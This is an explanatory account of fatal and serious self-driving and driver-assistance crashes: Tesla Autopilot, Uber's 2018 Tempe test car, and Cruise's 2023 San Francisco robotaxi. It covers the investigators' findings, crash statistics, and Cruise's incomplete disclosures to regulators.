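The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The car recorded no input from Brown in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. He had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck, but he did not brake or steer.

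The car did not react either. The NTSB explained that Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not a truck crossing the car's path. This was a more basic explanation than Tesla's, which was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. None of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked had a braking system designed for crossing traffic. The engineers knew about this limitation, and the driver was supposed to watch for crossing vehicles and brake.

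Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip and detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The longest it went without detecting his hands or warning him was nearly six minutes. It displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those warnings were followed by a chime. He always responded before the second, louder chime. This met the system's requirements, since it would keep driving as long as he touched the wheel every few minutes.

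The NTSB concluded that Brown was inattentive but could not say why. It found no evidence that any of the devices it examined had been in use, though two were too badly damaged to be sure. The widespread story that he had been watching a film came from the truck driver, who said he could hear one playing in the wreck.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. The car had map data that could be used to identify the type of road, but it let Brown use Autopilot on roads with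 junctions and cross traffic. On the day of the findings, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Autopilot had given Brown "far too much leeway" to stop watching the road, according to Good Morning America.

Eight months earlier, in January 2017, NHTSA had closed its own investigation of the crash without finding a defect. It had looked for cases where the systems failed to perform as designed and correctly found none, but the design allowed the car to drive for minutes at a time with nobody watching.

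Tesla tightened the rules in September 2016. A driver who ignored three sets of alerts lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. Above 45 mph, the first alert now came after two minutes with no hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another vehicle. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in 2018 set the limit for lane-keeping systems at 15 seconds.

### The same crash, many times over

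On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was using Autopilot on a highway in Mountain View, California, when his Model X steered left out of its lane, sped up to about 71 mph and hit a concrete barrier, killing him. The NTSB concluded that he had relied too heavily on Autopilot and that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. His injuries were worse because nobody had replaced the crash cushion after an earlier accident.

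After Brown's crash in Williston, the NTSB wrote that steering force was a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is mainly a visual task. Huang's crash in Mountain View supported this. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the last minute before the crash, longer than Brown's were detected during his whole trip.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

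| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hits something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switches off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: cause could not be determined | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |

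The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long before the crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was over ten, and less than two seconds in only eight. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

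One of the crashes closely resembled the one in Williston that killed Brown seven years earlier. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died.

These figures come only from crashes, so they cannot show what share of Autopilot users stop paying attention. They mostly leave out drivers who noticed the hazard in time and braked. People also look at their phones in cars with no automation, and NHTSA had no matching sample of Teslas driven by hand for comparison. The stronger evidence against Autopilot is that the drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks failed to keep them attentive.

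NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver assistance systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that could be used almost anywhere. If a Tesla driver made a small steering correction, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from steering. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency objected to Autopilot's name as well, which suggests that the driver is not in control. Cummings and Ryan had noted in 2014 that BMW told customers its cruise control was "not intended to serve as an autopilot".

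### The recall, the verdict and Full Self-Driving

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model it had built with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States, and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter controls. In a filing quoted by NHTSA, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion about the Williston crash six years earlier.

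NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, agreeing that the controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

Juries had mostly sided with Tesla until August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found the company partly liable in the Benavides case. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one third to Tesla.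 It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal.

The jury, like the NTSB in its finding on Williston, treated the driver's inattention and the design that permitted it as joint causes. One jury's decision is weak evidence about Autopilot in general, though, and this case is less typical than Brown's because McGee had his foot on the accelerator.

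Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also handles city streets. Despite the name, the version in customers' cars is only a driver-assistance system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, and in 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. In October 2025, the agency opened another investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane.

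The visibility problem makes the driver's job harder than the researchers of 2016 described. They worried about people who take ten seconds to respond to a warning, but if the warning comes one second before the crash, even a driver who responds instantly will probably be too late. The driver has to notice before the warning that the car cannot see, and gets very little practice at this when the car copes with city traffic for weeks at a time.

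### How many people have died

Death counts vary with what they include. By October 2025, public reports had linked 65 deaths worldwide to Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. NHTSA investigations or expert testimony had confirmed the system's involvement in 54 of them, and NHTSA had attributed two to Full Self-Driving. In 2023, Cummings reported at least 25 confirmed US deaths in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum), but that figure covers all "automotive AI", including other companies' cars.

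Autopilot can be involved in a fatal crash without having caused it. Of the 956 crashes NHTSA reviewed, 29 were fatal, and the agency set aside 15 of those because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive or Autopilot was not fully on. People can cite all 29 fatal crashes or only the 13 frontal ones, depending on whether they want a large or small number.

Some Autopilot crashes also go uncounted. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar device goes off. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. The agency found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data had missed, including severe ones. Deaths are harder to miss than minor crashes, but investigators may never learn that Autopilot was on, particularly outside the United States.

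### Could Autopilot still be safer per mile?

Autopilot could save more lives than it costs even if complacency kills some drivers. In their article, Cummings and Ryan describe how the accident rate of commercial jets fell from about 4 per million departures to 1.4 as airlines adopted more automation from the mid-1970s. They gave automation much of the credit, even though it had also produced new kinds of accident. A list of Autopilot deaths, however long, cannot rule out a similar net benefit on the roads.

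The raw count of 54 deaths is not obviously high. At the US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about that many in 5 billion miles of ordinary driving, and Tesla's customers have driven farther than that with these systems on.

Tesla reports far fewer crashes per mile when Autopilot is on, but this doesn't prove that Autopilot makes driving safer. People use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets whoever is driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. Autopilot would still have the lower overall crash rate, because more of its miles are on highways.

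| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 90% | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 |
| Autopilot off | 30% | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775 |

The apparent 58% reduction in crashes with Autopilot comes entirely from where people use it. The comparison is also biased if drivers switch it off in heavy rain or at roadworks, because the most dangerous miles then count as manual driving.

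Comparing Teslas with the national average creates other problems. The average American car is more than 12 years old, and many cars have no automatic emergency braking. Teslas are newer, protect their occupants better and brake for obstacles whether or not Autopilot is on. Tesla owners also differ from other drivers in age and income. Tesla counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, so its figures are not comparable with totals that include every crash reported to the police.

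Researchers who have tried to correct for these differences have not found the benefit. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's published rates for road type and driver age, and Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. In 2024 the IIHS compared insurance claims and crash records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. The study did not cover Teslas, so its result applies only roughly to Autopilot. By contrast, IIHS studies have found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Drivers still do the driving and the system brakes only when they fail to react in time, so they have much less reason to stop paying attention.

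When NHTSA cleared Autopilot in January 2017, it reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after the company installed automatic steering, but that figure had no sound basis. NHTSA later explained that it had not checked whether the steering was on in any of the crashes. Quality Control Systems, a small statistical consultancy, then sued for the data and found that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after the installation. That estimate is also unreliable, because those cars were a minority and may have been unusual.

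It is still unclear whether Autopilot has raised or lowered the number of deaths, but a large effect in either direction looks unlikely. If Autopilot had met Musk's target of being ten times safer than average, or were several times worse than a human driver, the difference would probably show up even in poor data.

### Scoring the warning

The harm occurred in the way the researchers had described. Drivers came to trust a system that nearly always worked, stopped watching it, and did not respond when it encountered something it could not handle. Investigators documented this in individual crashes with second-by-second data, so the prediction is unlikely to have been a lucky guess. A paid safety operator in Tempe had the same lapse in 2018, which suggests that careless customers are not the whole explanation.

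Cummings's most vivid warning, that people would climb into the back seat, also proved right but mattered less. Police in California arrested a man for riding that way in 2021. Brown was in the driver's seat with his belt fastened, and nearly all the documented deaths involve people who were in the driver's seat but not watching the road.

Nobody predicted when driver inattention would cause harm, but the harm came early. Gao died three months after Tesla released Autopilot, and Brown died 53 days after Cummings testified. The warning probably came true quickly because it concerned a product already on sale and a human weakness that psychologists had studied for decades, while most forecasts about driverless cars assumed a technology that did not exist yet.

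None of the forecasters estimated how many deaths to expect per 100 million miles, or said whether complacency would outweigh the benefits of a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from other cars, so Norman and Cummings could have been right about everything they wrote whether Autopilot killed 50 people or 5,000.

The number is missing partly because NHTSA has not required manufacturers to report the miles driven with these systems on. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require them to report both miles and crashes. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021.

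## Tempe, 2018: the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking away from the road. Companies testing driverless cars paid operators to supervise the cars, which ought to have been more reliable than relying on customers, as Tesla did with Autopilot.

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped.

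The next day Tempe's police chief said that a human or a computer would have struggled to avoid the crash because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. She appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before the impact, but the video made the road look darker than it was. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a police test four nights later, in which an officer in the same Volvo could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg at about 350 feet.

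### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its software recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
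| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so a collision is imminent |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have calculated such a path from a pedestrian's movements, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

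Herzberg's movement should have shown that she was crossing the road, however the software labeled her. But each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position does not reveal speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never predicted that she would enter the Volvo's path.

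The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limit allowed if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

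The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car had slowed by about 5 mph by then, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

Uber said it had added the delay because of false alarms, and it had some reason to worry about them. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may get hit from behind, and in 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which left the response entirely to the operator.

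### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo had come from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's setup disabled them whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

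Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, even with no response from the driver, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It did not need to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulated car began emergency braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That was only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software identified the emergency, so the large difference in outcome came mostly from braking hard at once.

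Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same car model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

The technical obstacles were solvable. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command took priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

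### One operator, and little supervision

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time while the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

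The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash. Vasquez was watching television at work, and the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her choice to watch is compatible with that explanation, because she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and probably would not have tried to watch a show if the car had often needed her help.

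Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one at the wheel and one noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for easier note-taking and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. An Uber spokesman said the second person had been there only to deal with data. But people are less likely to watch television at work with a colleague beside them, and a colleague might have seen Herzberg.

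Uber banned operators from using phones and had cameras that could catch them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

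The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona did little to make up for this. An August 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars on public roads without applying to the state, as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before Herzberg's death, required a written safety statement only from companies that tested with nobody in the car. Uber always had an operator on board, so it never had to submit anything.

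The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

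### Who was to blame

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have handled the case, stepped aside because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. The Yavapai County Attorney took over and in March 2019 found no basis for charging the company. A Maricopa grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the court sentenced her to three years of probation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber ten days after the crash, on undisclosed terms.

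The case against Vasquez is strong. Her main task was to watch the road, she knew that Uber banned phones, and she could have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier. She also told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash, but records from the tablet and the streaming company contradicted her account.

Even if a more careful person had taken Vasquez's shift, another operator might well have had a similar crash later, since Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones. If Uber had kept a second person in the car or found a way to leave Volvo's automatic braking on, Herzberg would probably have survived even with Vasquez at the wheel. Uber was better placed than any one operator to prevent this kind of death. That doesn't make the company guilty of a crime, but prosecuting only Vasquez did little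 to address the conditions that made her lapse so dangerous.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, spread the blame more widely in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributed "automation complacency" to both Vasquez and Uber's managers, because the managers had dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well. He also held Herzberg partly responsible, though he acknowledged that some would call this victim-blaming. She had crossed in front of an approaching car, and tests found about ten times the therapeutic dose of methamphetamine in her system. But the central reservation had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to cross, despite signs telling pedestrians not to. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after she died.

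### What forecasters had foreseen

In their January 2015 white paper, Sivak and Schoettle named jaywalking pedestrians among the causes of crashes that a self-driving car might be unable to prevent. Their example was a drunk pedestrian who steps suddenly into the road. They wrote that a computer could react faster than a person, but the car might still be too close to stop in time.

The example resembles the Tempe crash, but the cause was different. The Volvo detected Herzberg from 350 feet away and could have stopped in about 70 feet with full braking. It ran out of room only because the software took 4.4 seconds to predict that she would be in the car's path.

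Another passage in the same paper comes much closer. Sivak and Schoettle argued that experienced drivers learn to anticipate what other people on the road will do, and that programmers might be unable to give a computer all of that knowledge. They doubted that fast calculation and constant vigilance would necessarily make up for the missing knowledge. Most drivers who saw a woman walking a bicycle across a road would expect her to keep going. Uber's car detected her in good time, but its software could not predict that she would.

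Uber had been much more confident. At a 2017 press event in Tempe, its operators said the sensors were good at anticipating jaywalkers, especially in the dark, and that the car would stop before the operator could even see them. Yet Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB they encountered them routinely, so the company knew jaywalking was common.

Some Uber employees made a more accurate forecast. When the company removed the second operator, they told managers that one person alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving, according to two people familiar with Uber's operations. They gave this specific warning while Uber could still have reversed the decision, and it came true within about six months.

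None of these forecasts included a rate. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, while American drivers average about 90 million miles per death. The comparison rests on a single death, and it exaggerates the danger because Uber also tested on other routes and in other cities.

### The backlash that was supposed to follow

Many people in the field worried more about the public's reaction to the first death than about the death itself. Nextgov's *Can Google’s Driverless Car Project Survive a Fatal Accident?* (2016) reported that almost all of the dozens of researchers and engineers its writer had interviewed brought up the first fatal crash in which a self-driving car was to blame, and warned that such a crash "could doom the entire effort". Six days before Herzberg died, 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Much Will a Fatal Accident Set Back Self-Driving Cars?*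 (2018) predicted that a fatal crash would increase anxiety and reduce demand. Three days after her death, Marshall's *SelfDriving Cars And The Hindenburg Phenomenon* (2018) said the cars might be "on a road to oblivion".

There was some evidence against this at the time. As Nextgov pointed out, ordinary cars had killed so many people by the 1920s that American cities held parades for the dead, but people kept buying cars.

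Public fear did rise after Tempe. AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The first three figures come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), the 2019 figure from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, and the last two from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Among millennials, who had been the most enthusiastic about the technology, the share reporting fear rose from 49% to 64% after the crash, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018).

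Herzberg's death probably caused some, but not necessarily all, of the ten-point increase. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) notes that the survey also followed Walter Huang's fatal Autopilot crash that March. Fear was still lower in April 2018 than in early 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% of respondents still expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

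People later became less afraid of the cars without coming to trust them more. In 2018, 20% of drivers told AAA they would trust a self-driving car and 7% were unsure. In 2025, InsideEVs reported, only 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which used a separate annual survey, found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis from 2019 to 2025. In the spring of 2026, most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has hundreds of cars, still doubted that driverless taxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

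The industry has grown despite widespread distrust, since a robotaxi company needs only enough willing passengers to fill its cars. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, two and a half years after Herzberg's death.

The consequences were much more serious for Uber than for other companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, which paused their road tests only temporarily. Uber stopped all testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber let its California permit lapse and closed the Tempe operation in May 2018. In December it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, Urmson's company. The crash delayed Uber's program and damaged its reputation, but Uber's technology was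 also behind its rivals', so it might have sold the unit anyway.

Lawmakers did not turn against the technology either. In April 2018, the month after the crash, California extended its rules to cover cars with nobody inside. That July, Pennsylvania published guidance that required companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance, but it did not require companies to apply for a permit. Arizona still had no approval process for tests with an operator on board when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, so other companies could legally test there as Uber had.

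At the federal level, NHTSA merely invited companies to report on their own safety. Only 16 had done so by then, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and having NHTSA evaluate them. Even so, the NTSB told a Senate committee when presenting its Tempe findings that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance technology could significantly reduce road deaths.

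## Cruise, 2023: a crash made worse by the car and by the company's account of it

In October 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors had bought in 2016, sent NHTSA a required crash report about a woman its car had hit in San Francisco. Cruise left out of the report that the car had then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Over the next 14 months Cruise lost its California permits, admitted to filing a false report and lost General Motors' funding for robotaxis.

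Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

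### The crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

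| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The software orders braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 mph |
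| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting the woman, and fled afterwards. The robotaxi had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

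Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her depends on when it should have reacted. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and she landed in its lane at just that moment. No car reacts instantly, and this one took about half a second, so reacting to her landing would have been too late. If it had slowed when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier, it would have had time to stop.

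Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But by Exponent's own figures, someone who noticed the Nissan's collision and responded in two seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough to avoid hitting her, though a typical driver would have braked too late.

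Koopman pointed to an earlier mistake. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She was, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back into its lane.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to get out of traffic after some collisions. Engineers aim for a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. This usually means pulling over, because a car stopped in a live lane may get hit by another vehicle or block an ambulance. Cruise had also faced months of complaints about its cars blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman thought these complaints might explain why the car was so quick to move, but Exponent's published analysis,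 which Cruise redacted heavily, does not cover this.

Pulling over is dangerous if somebody is under the car, and Cruise had partly allowed for this. The software estimated a collision's severity from the type of object involved and which side of the car was hit. It treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A frontal collision with a person was supposed to trigger an emergency stop and keep the car where it was. For a side collision, the software chose a milder response and moved the car to the outermost lane.

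The software classified this as a side collision because it placed the woman beside the car. It calculated the point of impact from her last tracked position, but she was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

That mistake alone should not have made the car move, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop. But the car's map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software moved the car to find a better place to stop. If the software had identified the point of impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

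A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. Her body resisted the car's movement until a wheel spun. The software misclassified this as a mechanical problem and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no ordinary software fault. The code ran as Cruise had written it, but with false information about where the woman was. The car had followed her for more than half a minute before it lost track of her and drove off as if she had gone. Uber's car in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification.

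Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could have checked, and they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. According to notes from a later company interview, one of the remote staff "could see and hear the bumps". Fortune (2024) reported that investigators never established exactly what the team saw.

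Koopman proposed that the car wait for a person's approval before moving after a crash that may have injured someone. This would block the lane a little longer, but that is a minor problem compared with driving over a casualty. He also thought a safety operator in the car would probably have prevented the dragging.

### What Cruise told people

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives had a video that showed the Nissan's involvement, and they spent the night trying to correct the story. One of them wrote that the company was "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew about the dragging that evening, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road.

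At 3:45 am, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a group chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard this before the company began briefing officials later that morning. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 am and decided not to change the public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

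| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended at the impact | Nothing |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Part of the full video, then all of it by upload that afternoon | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Nothing |
| California Public Utilities Commission | No video, though Cruise says it offered one | Nothing |
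| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer the officials' questions. Wood played it from a home computer whose connection kept failing. In the NHTSA meeting, he paused it at the impact to take questions and, according to at least two people there, never restarted it. Notes from the preparatory meeting show that Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team had an answer ready in case NHTSA asked about it, but NHTSA never did.

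The DMV, which issues California's permits for driverless cars, says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported Cruise's reply that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the officials might not have been able to see the end. A search of Wood's computer did not show which account was right, and one Cruise employee who attended agreed with the DMV. Two employees told the investigators they had heard that a colleague was relieved after the meeting, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

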